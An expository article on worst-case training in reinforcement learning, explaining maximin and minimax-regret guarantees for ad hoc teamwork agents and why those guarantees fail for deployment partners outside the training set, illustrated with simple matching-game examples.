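# Worst-case training guarantees when deployment scenarios lie outside the support of the training prior

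## Scenarios, priors and training against the worst case

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act and rewarding it for good results. Most of this training takes place in simulation, which never matches the place of deployment exactly. A warehouse robot, for example, will meet heaps of objects that its designers did not model. Worst-case training deals with part of this uncertainty. The developer collects a finite set of situations and searches for the behaviour with the highest expected reward in the least favourable one. The solution comes with a proof that expected reward will not fall below a known number in any situation in the set, or in any random mixture of them, but the proof does not cover situations outside the set.

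The problem is acute in ad hoc teamwork, where an agent must cooperate with partners it has never met. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) applied worst-case training to this setting and worked out what it guarantees.

### Scenarios, utility and regret

A policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of observations and actions. A scenario, σ, is everything the agent does not control in one deployment, such as its partners' policies or the layout of a maze. Researchers who study automatically generated environments call a scenario a "level".

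In work on several interacting agents, the term "scenario" comes from Melting Pot, a test suite that Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). A scenario combines a substrate (the map, objects and physical rules of a simulated world) with a background population of other players. It also fixes how many players run the policy under test. Leibo and colleagues illustrate why this number matters with the example of a car manufacturer, which cannot know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Villin and colleagues accordingly define a scenario in a game of m players as a number c of copies of the agent together with the policies of the other m − c players. Melting Pot uses its scenarios only for testing, whereas Villin and colleagues also train on scenarios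 of this kind.

If the partners' policies are fixed, the agent's task is an ordinary single-agent one, even though it involves several players. With one partner, the agent picks action a in a given state, the partner picks action b with a probability set by its policy, and the pair (a, b) determines the probabilities of the next state and the expected reward. Averaging these over the partner's choice of b gives probabilities and an expected reward that depend only on the state and the agent's action. The agent can therefore treat the partner as a source of randomness in the environment, like a slippery floor. If the partner remembers earlier moves, its memory becomes part of the environment's hidden state. This does not work for a partner that keeps learning from one episode to the next, because its policy is not fixed.

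In a simple example game, an agent and a partner each choose side A or side B once, without seeing the other's choice. Both receive 1 if the sides match and 0 otherwise. The training set contains two partners, one who chooses A with probability 0.9 and one who does so with probability 0.6. An agent that always chooses A therefore matches the first partner 90% of the time and the second 60%.

The utility U(π,σ) is the expected total reward of policy π in scenario σ over the T steps of an episode. When there are several copies of the agent, Villin and colleagues average this over the copies. In the matching game, T is 1 and the utilities are easy to list.

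| Agent's policy | Partner plays A with probability 0.9 | Partner plays A with probability 0.6 | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A or B with equal probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The regret R(π,σ) is the best utility any policy could achieve in scenario σ, minus the utility of π there. Always playing A is the best reply to both training partners, so its regret is zero with both, although its utility with the second is only 0.6. Regret measures what the agent loses by not knowing the scenario, whereas utility can also be low because no policy can do well in that scenario.

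### Priors

A prior, β, is a probability distribution over the scenarios in the training set, Σ. Its support is the set of scenarios with positive probability. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, distinguish two interpretations of a prior. It can be the designer's belief about which scenario is the true one, or the distribution from which the scenario is actually drawn at random. Under both interpretations, the utility of a policy π under β, written U(π,β), is its average utility across the scenarios, weighted by their probabilities.

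The L1 distance between two distributions over the same finite set of outcomes is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each outcome. Total variation distance is half the L1 distance. In the matching game, the two training partners' probabilities differ by 0.3 on A and by 0.3 on B, so the partners are 0.6 apart in L1 distance and 0.3 apart in total variation.

Developers often train on a uniform prior, which gives every scenario the same probability. The resulting policy is the best one for that prior but may be poor for others. Suppose the training set has nine partners who play A with probability 0.9 and a tenth who plays A with probability 0.2. Under the uniform prior, the best policy is to always play A, which earns 0.83 on average. It earns only 0.2 with the tenth partner, so if that partner is the common one in deployment, the policy will earn much less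 than 0.83 on average.

### The game against nature

Worst-case training replaces the fixed prior with an opponent. The agent chooses a policy to maximize utility, and a second player, conventionally called "nature", chooses a prior over Σ to minimize it. Nature is a way to express ignorance and does not require believing that the world is hostile. Neither player sees the other's choice. Villin and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the developer does not know how partners are distributed in the world, and that this distribution does not depend on which policy the developer picks.

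Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the game has a solution when the scenarios, states and actions are finite in number and the episode has a fixed length. Utility is linear in nature's choice because U(π,β) is by definition a weighted average over scenarios. Shifting a tenth of the probability from one scenario to another changes utility by a tenth of the difference between them. A policy that randomises during the episode is equivalent to a lottery over deterministic policies, held once before the episode begins. There are finitely many deterministic policies, and the agent's utility is the average of theirs, weighted by the odds of the lottery. The game therefore reduces to a finite table with deterministic policies as rows and scenarios as columns.

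For a table of this kind, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the minimax theorem states that it makes no difference who commits first:

max over π of min over β of U(π,β) = min over β of max over π of U(π,β) = v

Here v is the value of the game. A policy that attains the left-hand side is a maximin policy, π*, and a prior that attains the middle expression is a worst-case prior, β*.

This result depends on letting the agent randomise. Suppose the second training partner instead plays A with probability 0.2. Always playing A then secures only 0.2 and always playing B only 0.1, but a coin flip between the two secures 0.5 with either partner. Without randomising, the agent could secure at most 0.2, while nature could hold it down to 0.5 but no lower, so the game would have no value.

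If the policy is fixed and known, its utility under any prior is an average over scenarios, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest term. Nature can therefore minimise the policy's utility by choosing a single scenario, without randomising. The policy's lowest utility over all priors on Σ thus equals its lowest utility over the individual scenarios in Σ, which a developer can find by checking each one, since Σ is finite.

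*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses almost exactly this tabular form of the game. A language model writes both policies and environments as Python code. The system runs every policy in every environment for 100 episodes, enters the average scores in a table, and computes the mixture of policies with the highest worst-case score. The agent draws one policy from this mixture at the start of each episode. The language model then proposes several new environments, and the system adds the one in which the mixture scores lowest to the table and starts again. The worst-case score at any point covers only the environments already in the table.

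### What the solution guarantees

The maximin policy π* has utility of at least v, the floor, in every scenario in Σ. Its utility under any prior on Σ is an average of these values, so it is at least v. The policy is also optimal under the worst-case prior β*, because its utility there is v and no policy can do better.

In the matching game with the original partners (0.9 and 0.6), the maximin policy always plays A and v is 0.6. The worst-case prior β* puts all its weight on the 0.6 partner, because any weight on the other partner would raise what the agent can earn. The floor still covers both partners, because it holds for every scenario in Σ, including those to which β* gives no weight.

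Finding β* and then training the agent on it in the ordinary way yields a best response to β*, which has the second property but may lack the first. In the original matching game it has both, because the best response to the 0.6 partner is also the maximin policy. With partners at 0.9 and 0.2, however, the worst-case prior gives the first partner probability 3/7 and the second 4/7, so the agent faces A half the time and every policy earns exactly 0.5 on average. Always playing A is thus a best response to β*, but it earns only 0.2 with the second partner, while a coin flip guarantees 0.5.

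Kleine Buening and colleagues found the same pattern in a task with two possible environments, using regret in place of utility. Two deterministic policies were both best responses to the worst-case prior, but each did well under priors on one side of it and badly under priors on the other. The minimax policy was a mixture of the two, and its regret was the same under every prior. Training therefore has to solve for the policy and the prior together. The usual method, gradient descent-ascent, alternates between small steps that improve the policy under the current prior and small steps that shift the prior towards scenarios where the policy does badly. For finite sets of environments and a standard type of policy, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this method reaches an approximately stationary point, where small changes bring little further improvement. This is a weaker result than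 reaching the maximin policy. A trained agent's guaranteed utility is its own lowest utility across Σ, which may lie below v.

A further caveat applies to scenarios with several copies of the agent. Two copies of the same policy playing the matching game together match half the time if each flips its own coin between A and B, but always match if they share one coin. A randomising policy is therefore no longer equivalent to a lottery over deterministic ones, and linearity on the agent's side fails, unless the copies share their random draw. This problem does not arise with one copy among fixed partners. Villin and colleagues state that a value exists for any number of copies, but they also note that with more than one copy the game is no longer a single-agent problem, and in training they replace the other copies with older, frozen versions of the policy. The floor still holds because it needs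 linearity only in the prior, but optimality under β* is less secure.

### Utility or regret

A known weakness of maximin utility is that one hopeless scenario in Σ is enough to make the guarantee empty. If the matching game includes a partner who never turns up, the reward with that partner is 0 whatever the agent does. Every policy then has a lowest utility of 0, nature puts all its weight on the absent partner, and the agent has nothing to learn from.

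Dennis, Jaques and colleagues observed this in practice in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). They trained one program to build mazes and another to solve them. When the builder was rewarded for the solver's failure, it learned to build mazes with unreachable goals. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second solver that works on the same mazes. The builder's reward is the second solver's score minus the first's, which estimates the first solver's regret. An impossible maze gives the builder no reward, because both solvers fail. Dennis and colleagues then tested the trained solvers on mazes designed by hand, with fifty trials for each maze and method. In the two mazes with the lowest success rates, the PAIRED solver succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials, compared with 10% and 0% for the solver trained with the builder rewarded only for failure. A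 solver trained on random layouts never succeeded in either. The mazes were new to all the solvers, so these results are evidence about transfer, but no theorem guarantees them.

In the regret version of the game, the agent picks a policy to minimise expected regret, and nature picks a prior over Σ to maximise it. This game also has a value when Σ is finite. Its solution, the minimax-regret policy, has the lowest achievable worst-case regret on Σ, and its expected regret is at most the game's value under every prior on Σ. In the original matching game the value is zero, because always playing A has zero regret with either partner. Hopeless scenarios don't affect the solution because every policy has zero regret in them.

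Dennis and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee for cases where success and failure are clearly distinct. If the gap in reward between the two is large enough, and some single policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then a minimax-regret policy does so too. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) restates the result as a guarantee that at equilibrium the agent can solve every solvable level. The single-policy condition fails when two solvable levels look alike but call for opposite actions, because no policy can then succeed in both. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem in its main theorem by assuming that the agent observes which level it is in. Under that assumption, a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε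 of the best achievable return under any deployment distribution over the specified set of levels.

Minimizing worst-case regret can lower worst-case utility. In the matching game with partners at 0.9 and 0.2, the minimax-regret policy plays A with probability 4/7. Its highest regret is 0.34, against 0.40 for the coin flip, but its lowest utility is 0.46, against 0.50. Villin and colleagues recommend utility where no benefit could justify a result below some threshold, as in surgery, and regret where the aim is to avoid doing much worse than was possible. Regret also takes more computation, since the developer must find or estimate the best achievable utility in each scenario.

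To keep utility usable, Villin and colleagues assume that in every training scenario at least two policies earn different amounts. This excludes the partner who never turns up but still allows a partner with whom the best policy earns 0.01 and the worst earns 0. That partner alone would lower v to 0.01 or less. Sygkounas and colleagues, whose system also minimises utility, rely on hand-written checks to reject infeasible mazes and name regret as a possible remedy for unsolvable ones.

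### From statistical decision theory to reinforcement learning

Both criteria are much older than reinforcement learning. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, traces the maximin approach in statistics to Abraham Wald, who in 1950 thought it reasonable when a prior does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter. Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and called the criterion "ultrapessimistic" because it could lead a decision maker to ignore any amount of relevant evidence. Manski confirms this for choices between medical treatments, where the maximin rule ignores the trial data entirely. Maximin and minimax regret agree in special cases, such as when the best achievable result is the same in every scenario. Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954 that minimax regret can violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not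 change the ranking of the others.

According to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019), the regret measure seems to go back to Savage's review. Savage called it "loss" and disliked the word "regret", which apparently came from John Milnor. Dennis and colleagues match the main training methods to older decision rules: random environments to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, utility-minimising adversaries to Wald's maximin, and PAIRED to Savage's minimax regret.

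In the minimax-Bayes approach, nature chooses the worst prior without knowing the agent's policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues credit the idea to James Berger's 1985 textbook on statistical decision theory. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis tried it on sequential decision problems in 2014 and concluded that it seemed achievable for small problems, but that no useful procedure existed for larger ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues' 2023 paper supplied the existence results and the gradient method, and compared the resulting policies with the usual alternative, a best response to the uniform prior. On sets of 16 randomly generated environments, the minimax policy had clearly lower worst-case regret than that alternative.

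Kleine Buening and colleagues also examined infinite families of environments. It remained an open question whether the game has a value there, so they could look only for approximate solutions. They tested three policies under six priors, and the approximate minimax policy was the most robust overall. It was more robust than the best response to the approximate worst-case prior, a shortcut whose risk is illustrated by the matching game with partners at 0.9 and 0.2.

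## Why the guarantee ends at the training set

The maximin policy π* earns at least v on average as long as all the probability lies on scenarios in Σ. The same policy can lose this guarantee in deployment, because deployment can put probability on scenarios outside Σ.

Nature's distribution, ν, may give some probability, q, to scenarios outside Σ, where training has established nothing about the policy. The bound then becomes

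U(π*,ν) ≥ (1 − q)v + q·u_min

where u_min is the lowest total reward the game allows. If q is 0, this is the original floor. If the developer knows nothing about q, it could be 1, and only u_min remains.

Kleine Buening and colleagues need certain conditions for v to exist, such as a finite set of scenarios and a known reward function. A developer can check these in advance because they concern the game played in training. But a training run provides no evidence about whether ν puts weight outside Σ, which depends on the world outside training.

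### A partner who always plays B

In the original matching game, with training partners at 0.9 and 0.6, the maximin policy always plays A and has a floor of 0.6. Suppose it meets a partner in deployment who always plays B. The two never match, so the agent's utility is 0, the lowest the game allows. Its regret is 1, because an agent that always played B would have matched every time. Unlike the partner who never turns up, this one can be matched, and an agent that knew what to expect would do better with it than with either training partner.

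If Σ had included the always-B partner, training would have produced a different policy. An agent that plays A with probability p earns 0.1 + 0.8p with the 0.9 partner, 0.4 + 0.2p with the 0.6 partner and 1 − p with the always-B partner. The minimum of these three payoffs is largest at p = 0.5, where they all equal 0.5. The maximin policy would therefore play A and B with equal probability, and v would be 0.5.

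| Partner in deployment | Always A (maximin without the always-B partner in Σ) | Coin flip (maximin with the always-B partner in Σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Plays A with probability 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Plays A with probability 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Always plays B | 0 | 0.5 |

If the agent meets only the 0.9 partner and the always-B partner in deployment, always playing A earns more on average than the coin flip as long as the always-B partner turns up less than 4/9 of the time. But training on the original two partners doesn't reveal that there is a choice to make, because the run looks the same whether or not always-B partners exist, and the coin flip scores lower with both training partners.

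Minimising worst-case regret on the original Σ would not have helped, since always playing A already had zero regret there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the example of a mouse that searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. If the cheese were there in every training maze, going to the corner would have zero regret, just as going to the cheese would. To guarantee that the agent learns the right goal, they assume that the developer can train on levels where the two goals diverge. They write that other assumptions may be necessary if no such level is available before deployment.

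The same reasoning applies to any game. Without an assumption linking nature's scenarios, S, to Σ, S may contain a scenario in which the trained policy does as badly as the game permits, so the only lower bound that holds in general is u_min. A higher bound requires a further fact about the game or about how S relates to Σ.

### Three kinds of mismatch

Deployment can differ from training in three ways, and only one of them breaks the floor.

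The training scenarios may occur in different proportions at deployment. The floor still holds, because it applies to every prior on Σ. If nine out of ten deployed partners are of the 0.6 kind, always playing A earns 0.63 on average, and no other proportions can lower that average below 0.6. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of changes between training and test data, calls this "subpopulation shift". In one of its datasets the groups are demographic, and some are a minority in the training data. The usual objective for such shifts is worst-case training, which minimises the highest error over the groups.

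The guarantee also covers mixtures of the training partners. A partner who plays A with probability 0.7 is not in Σ, but in a single round it gives every policy the same utility as meeting the 0.9 partner a third of the time and the 0.6 partner otherwise. The floor therefore applies to every partner between 0.6 and 0.9. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) describes the covered region as the convex hull of the training distributions, or all their mixtures. In longer games, a partner with an intermediate probability may lie outside the hull. Over two rounds, a partner who plays A with probability 0.7 independently each time chooses A twice with probability 0.49, while drawing one of the two training partners once per episode, with the same odds as before, gives 0.51.

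The floor does not cover deployment scenarios that are missing from training, such as the always-B partner. *WILDS* calls the corresponding problem "domain generalization", where researchers might train on data from some hospitals and test on data from another. The training and test domains are typically similar, to make the problem tractable, and the usual objective is average error rather than maximum error. In ad hoc teamwork, *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) makes the related criticism that agents trained on populations of partners often have limited ability to adapt beyond what they encountered in training.

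Training may also include scenarios that never occur in deployment. This is safe, because ν is still a distribution on Σ, but it can make the policy needlessly cautious. If Σ contains the always-B partner and every real partner plays A with probability 0.9, the coin flip earns 0.5, while always playing A would earn 0.9. A developer who adds every conceivable scenario to avoid missing any will incur this loss in full.

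Villin and colleagues write that the guarantees no longer hold on nature's distribution if its support differs from that of the training prior. This is slightly too strong for the floor, which is harmed only when nature's distribution puts weight outside Σ, not when its support is a narrower set inside Σ. They expect such outside weight because it is often impractical to replicate the true set of scenarios perfectly. For example, a surgical robot may have to work with surgeons whose habits differ widely. In their cooking experiments, they generate partners by varying how much each one values the others' rewards and how averse it is to losses, and they call this construction arbitrary.

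Σ also cannot contain every possible partner, because it is finite and even the matching game has a continuum of partners, one for each probability of playing A. A partner that plays A with probability 0.59 lies outside the hull, and always playing A earns 0.59 with it, just below the floor. The shortfall is small because this partner is close to one in Σ. Villin and colleagues make this idea precise with ε-nets.

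Another approach is to cover the best responses to possible partners rather than the partners themselves. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) considers the case where the developer does not know which teammates will be used for evaluation. It defines a coverage set as a set of policies that contains at least one best response to every possible teammate. In the matching game, "always A" and "always B" form such a set, since any partner has one of them as a best response. The original Σ contains two partners, but "always A" is the best response to both, so an agent trained on it has no reason to learn "always B". Knowing both replies still does not restore the floor, because the agent cannot find out within a single round which one suits its partner.

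### When the floor is global

In some games, a payoff guarantee proved on a small training set Σ holds in every possible scenario, however different from those in training. This happens when some policy earns at least w in every possible scenario and Σ contains a scenario in which no policy can earn more than w. The first condition makes the maximin value v on Σ at least w, and the second makes it at most w. So v equals w, the policy is a maximin policy on Σ, and its guarantee doesn't require deployment scenarios to be close to training ones. The Prisoner's Dilemma in Villin and colleagues' experiments is an example. Constant defection earns at least 1 per round with any partner, and no policy can earn more than 1 per round with a partner who always defects.

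This exception arises most naturally in two-player zero-sum games. *Simplex Neural Population Learning* (2022) notes that an equilibrium strategy in such a game maximises the worst-case return against all possible opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, choosing each move with probability 1/3 secures an average of 0 against anyone. If Σ contains three opponents, one who always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, this is the only maximin policy. Every policy averages 0 against an equal mixture of the three, and this mixture limits the guarantee just as a single scenario would. If Σ contains only the rock player, training produces an agent that always plays paper. Its worst-case return on Σ is 1, but it loses every game to the scissors player.

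Even when v equals w, the trained policy may not guarantee that value outside Σ, because other policies can tie with the secure policy on Σ. Suppose the only training partner in the matching game flips a coin. Every policy earns 0.5 with that partner, so v is 0.5, and an agent that flips a coin secures 0.5 with any partner. But always playing A is also a maximin policy on this Σ, and it earns 0 with a partner that always plays B. The developer therefore has to check that the policy itself is secure, not just that v equals w.

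In large games it is hard to find a set of opponents with the required property. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) are a family of methods that solve the game restricted to a small population of strategies, add a best response to that solution, and repeat. According to *Self-Play PSRO* (2022), the restricted solution can be arbitrarily exploitable by opponents outside the population until the process ends. Payoffs within the population are, in general, a poor guide to which strategies are missing from it, as shown by a worst-case result proved in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The result covers versions of PSRO that use only those payoffs to choose which mixture of strategies to respond to. For any such version and any number N, there is a game with N strategies in which it either never reaches an equilibrium or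 does so only after adding every strategy.

Cooperative tasks rarely allow a useful global floor. The agent's reward depends on what its partner contributes, and a partner who does nothing or blocks the way can often hold every policy to u_min, so no policy can guarantee more than that with all partners. If Σ includes such a partner, the floor is global but is only u_min. Villin and colleagues exclude such partners from training, which can raise the floor above u_min but means it no longer applies to every partner.

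Even when a cooperative task allows a secure payoff, that payoff may be small. In a matching game with ten options, choosing at random secures an expected payoff of 0.1 with any partner. If the pair must match three times in a row to earn anything, the secure payoff drops to 0.001.

The difficulty remains when performance is measured by regret. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, give an example with two possible partners in an endlessly repeated game. Each partner plays its preferred action as long as the agent plays the matching one, which gives the agent a reward of 2 per round. After a single mismatch, the partner switches permanently to a safe action, which gives the agent 1 per round. The two partners prefer different actions, so the agent's first move rules out the higher reward with one of them. The agent's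 best strategy for both is to pick one action at random and stick to it, which averages 1.5 with either partner, a regret of 0.5. Loftin and Oliehoek also considered more forgiving partners, with whom the long-run average reward of any fixed strategy does not depend on earlier play. They proved that in some games no learning algorithm can match the best fixed strategy with every partner of this kind.

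### Robustness to a list that the designer wrote

Worst-case training prepares the agent for the least favourable case among those the designer listed, so it does not by itself make the agent robust to cases outside that list. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) distinguishes robustness as a goal, meaning low worst-case error over all environments that could occur, from robust optimisation as a method, which minimises worst-case error over the training environments.

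Its example shows how a predictor chosen to minimize the worst-case training error can have a large error in a new environment. A program must predict a quantity Y from two measurements. Y equals the first measurement plus noise, and the second measurement equals Y times a factor that depends on the environment, plus noise. The factor is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. A predictor that uses only the first measurement has a mean squared error of 1 in every environment. The linear predictor with the lowest worst-case training error relies mostly on the second measurement and has an error of about 0.2 in both training environments. In an environment where the factor is −200, its error exceeds 300.

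The designer can extend the list, but the extension is itself an assumption. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* allows negative weights on training environments, as long as all the weights sum to 1. In the matching game, a weight of 3 on the 0.6 partner and −2 on the 0.9 partner gives 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.9 = 0, which is the always-B partner. If weights can go as low as −2, the policy with the best worst case is to flip a coin. If they can go only as low as −0.2, the best choice is still to always play A. The designer cannot tell from the training partners which limit is right.

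Sometimes the designer has evidence for the list. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes how to build a set of plausible transition probabilities from confidence intervals around observed frequencies. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the true probabilities, the floor has at least a 95% chance of holding. A designer who lists partners by hand has no such figure for the chance that the floor will hold.

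Go provides practical evidence because it is a zero-sum game, so a policy with a global floor must exist. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained KataGo, a superhuman Go program, over nine rounds against opponents built to beat it. The final version lost only a few percent of its games against the attacks it had trained on. A newly trained opponent then beat it in 81% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps per move, although training that opponent took less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo. The new attack was a variant of the old ones, in which the opponent captures a ring-shaped group of stones, and human players find the variants about equally easy to defend against. The result shows how little protection training against a list of past opponents may give, but it does not bear on the theorem, because KataGo's training only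 approximated a worst-case solution.

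## Measuring how close two scenarios are

Always playing A falls only slightly below the floor with the 0.59 partner, because that partner behaves almost like the 0.6 partner in the training set. To use this kind of similarity to extend the floor to new partners, a developer needs to measure how much two scenarios differ. Villin and colleagues base their measure on the partners' action probabilities.

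### The scenario distance

Take two scenarios with one partner each. The distance between the partners is the L1 distance between their action distributions, taken in the state where it is largest. With several partners, the sum of differences runs over the partners as well:

d(π,π′) = max over states s of Σ_i Σ_a |π_i(a|s) − π′_i(a|s)|

The index i runs over the partners, and a runs over the actions. Villin and colleagues call this quantity total variation, but their formula omits the usual factor of one half, so two single partners can be up to 2 apart. Differences add up across partners. If each of three partners differs from its counterpart by 0.1 in the same state, the scenarios are at least 0.3 apart with the partners paired in that order.

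The order in which a scenario lists its partners is arbitrary, because swapping players does not change the game. The scenario distance is therefore the smallest value of d over all reorderings, with the same reordering used in every state. Suppose the partners in one scenario have A-probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, and those in another have 0.2 and 0.85. In the listed order the scenarios are 1.4 + 1.3 = 2.7 apart, but after swapping the partners in one of them, they are only 0.1 apart.

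The definition compares only scenarios with the same number of copies of the agent. If the developer trained one copy with two partners and deployment has two copies with one partner, the distance is undefined, even if all the partners are familiar. The definition also assumes that both scenarios use the same game. To compare two mazes with different walls, a developer would have to measure differences in transition probabilities and rewards directly.

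### From a distance to a net

A finite training set Σ is an ε-net of nature's scenarios S if every scenario in S is less than ε away from some scenario in Σ. In the matching game, suppose Σ consists of the 0.9 and 0.6 partners, and S consists of partners at 0.88 and 0.55. The two sets share no scenario, but Σ is an ε-net of S for every ε above 0.1, because the 0.88 partner is 0.04 from the 0.9 partner and the 0.55 partner is 0.1 from the 0.6 partner. If S also contained the partner who always plays B, ε would have to exceed 1.2.

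In the first of these cases, all of nature's probability lies outside Σ, so q is 1 and the bound that uses only q guarantees no more than u_min. A net gives a better bound, which loses an amount proportional to ε. This holds even if S is infinite, as long as Σ has a member near each scenario in S. Σ may also contain partners who are far from everyone in S.

The floor can also hold when the distance is not small. In a single round, for example, it holds for a partner at 0.75, a mixture of the two training partners that is 0.3 away from each.

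### Where distance and effect come apart

The formula takes its maximum over states, but Villin and colleagues define policies on histories of observations and actions, and their proofs compare partners after the same history. For partners with memory, the maximum therefore has to run over histories. For example, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in their experiments has only one state. One training partner always cooperates, while another cooperates until the agent defects and then retaliates. Both cooperate in the first round, but after the agent defects, the first partner still cooperates with certainty and the second never does, so their distance is 2.

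Whether this distance matters depends on the agent. An agent that always cooperates earns 12 over three rounds with either partner, because it never triggers the retaliation. An agent that always defects earns 15 with the unconditional cooperator and 7 with the one that retaliates. The large distance is appropriate for a statement about all agents, but it overstates the difference for the cooperative one. Two partners that differ only in situations no agent could ever bring about would be interchangeable, but could still be 2 apart.

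A small distance can also have a large effect. Suppose an agent and a partner carry a crate and earn 1 for every step that ends with the crate in their hands. One partner never lets go. Another lets go with probability 0.05 at each step, after which the pair earn nothing more. The distance d between the partners is only 0.1. Over 20 steps, the pair earn 20 with the steady partner but about 12.2 on average with the other, because the small risk recurs at every step. Any bound based on d has to allow for this risk accumulating, so it weakens as episodes get longer.

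The distance between two deterministic partners is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they differ at all, whether they differ in one state out of a thousand or follow opposite conventions throughout. Some of these differences are irrelevant to the task. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) points out that players in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes together, can take many routes to complete the same job. Two partners who walk around a counter on different sides may be equally easy to work with, but their scenario distance is 2.

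### How many partners a net needs

In the matching game, a partner is defined by its probability of playing A. With ε = 0.1, each training partner covers an interval of width 0.1, so about ten partners, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, cover the whole range. (The exact number is eleven, because the strict inequality in the definition excludes the endpoints of each interval.) In a game with two states, a partner can combine any probability in one state with any probability in the other, so the net needs about 10 × 10 partners. For n states, it needs about 10ⁿ.

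Choosing the training partners more carefully does not avoid this growth. There are 11ⁿ partners whose probabilities are all multiples of 0.1, and any two of them are at least 0.2 apart. No training partner can be less than 0.1 from two of them, so covering them all that closely takes at least 11ⁿ training partners. With more actions per state, the number is even larger.

If partners have memory, the exponent in the net's size is the number of possible histories. Three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma have 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 possible histories, since each round has four outcomes. A net for all possible partners would need about 10²¹ members at ε = 0.1, and more than ten billion even at ε = 0.5. Villin and colleagues trained with nine partners in this game, but these nine form a net for the test set because the 512 test partners were sampled within 0.5 of them.

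Training populations are often this small. In their cooking experiments, Villin and colleagues trained with ten partners, each of which chooses actions after seeing a sequence of images. Ten partners are roughly enough to cover a single state with two actions at ε = 0.1. With four states there are already 16 deterministic partners, and a training partner can be less than 1 away from only one of them, so ten partners cannot form a net for all policies at any ε up to 1. Above 1, a single partner who flips a coin in every state forms a net, because it is at most 1 away from every policy. But this net is useless, since always playing A earns 0.5 with the coin flipper and 0 with the partner who always plays B.

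Ten partners can therefore form a useful net only if nature's partners occupy a small part of the space of policies. They would if people differed in only one or two traits and their behaviour changed gradually with those traits. Villin and colleagues generate their cooking partners by varying two preferences, but similar preferences need not produce similar policies. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, note that many cooperative games have several optimal but incompatible joint strategies, and that independent training runs may settle on different ones. The test partners in the cooking experiments came from the same procedure as the training partners, with a different random seed, but this does not bound their distance from the training set.

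Partners that reason differently but behave the same do not add to the count. In *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, Zeng and Doshi (2014) study an agent that plans with many candidate models of another agent. They group models that predict identical behaviour and keep one from each group, which does not make the agent's plan worse. They also try a coarser grouping that merges models prescribing the same action at a single time step. This leaves at most as many groups as there are actions, but the resulting plan is generally only approximate.

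### Comparing whole trajectories

A trajectory is the complete record of states and actions in an episode. In *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023) call two partners ε-similar if, whatever the agent does, each trajectory's probability with one partner is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times its probability with the other. If total rewards are never negative, switching partners then changes the agent's utility by at most the same factor, because utility is the sum of each trajectory's total reward multiplied by its probability.

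This guarantee does not weaken as episodes get longer, but its condition becomes harder to meet. In one round of the matching game, the 0.55 partner plays B with probability 0.45 and the 0.6 partner with probability 0.4. The ratio is 1.125, so ε must be at least 0.125. Over ten independent rounds, the 0.55 partner is about 3.2 times as likely as the 0.6 partner to play B every time, so the two are not ε-similar for any ε up to 1, the maximum the definition allows. Their scenario distance is still 0.1. The two crate carriers fail the condition for any ε below 1 even in a single step, because one of them has zero probability of letting go.

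Lupu and colleagues use trajectories to make training partners differ. Their measure generalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average divergence between each policy's distribution over trajectories and the population's average distribution. They consider state-by-state measures inadequate for games with several agents, where players must act on their whole observation history. Another setting restricts the comparison to nearby time steps, since policies could otherwise count as diverse because of a single action in a long sequence.

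This measure uses trajectories from each policy playing with itself. An unconditional cooperator and a partner that retaliates against defection both cooperate throughout these games, so the divergence between them is zero. The measure therefore supports no guarantee for an agent that defects.

Averages over states have a similar weakness. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* measures how often two teammates choose different actions in states sampled from games played with a random policy. Two teammates who differ in 1% of those states may differ in the state that decides the outcome, and a competent agent may reach that state far more often than a random policy would.

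### Grouping partners by their best response

A coverage set contains a best response to every possible partner. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, by Rahman, Cui and Stone, defines a minimum coverage set as one that stops being a coverage set if any member is removed. The paper proposes training the agent with one partner for each response in that set, so that the agent learns every response it might need.

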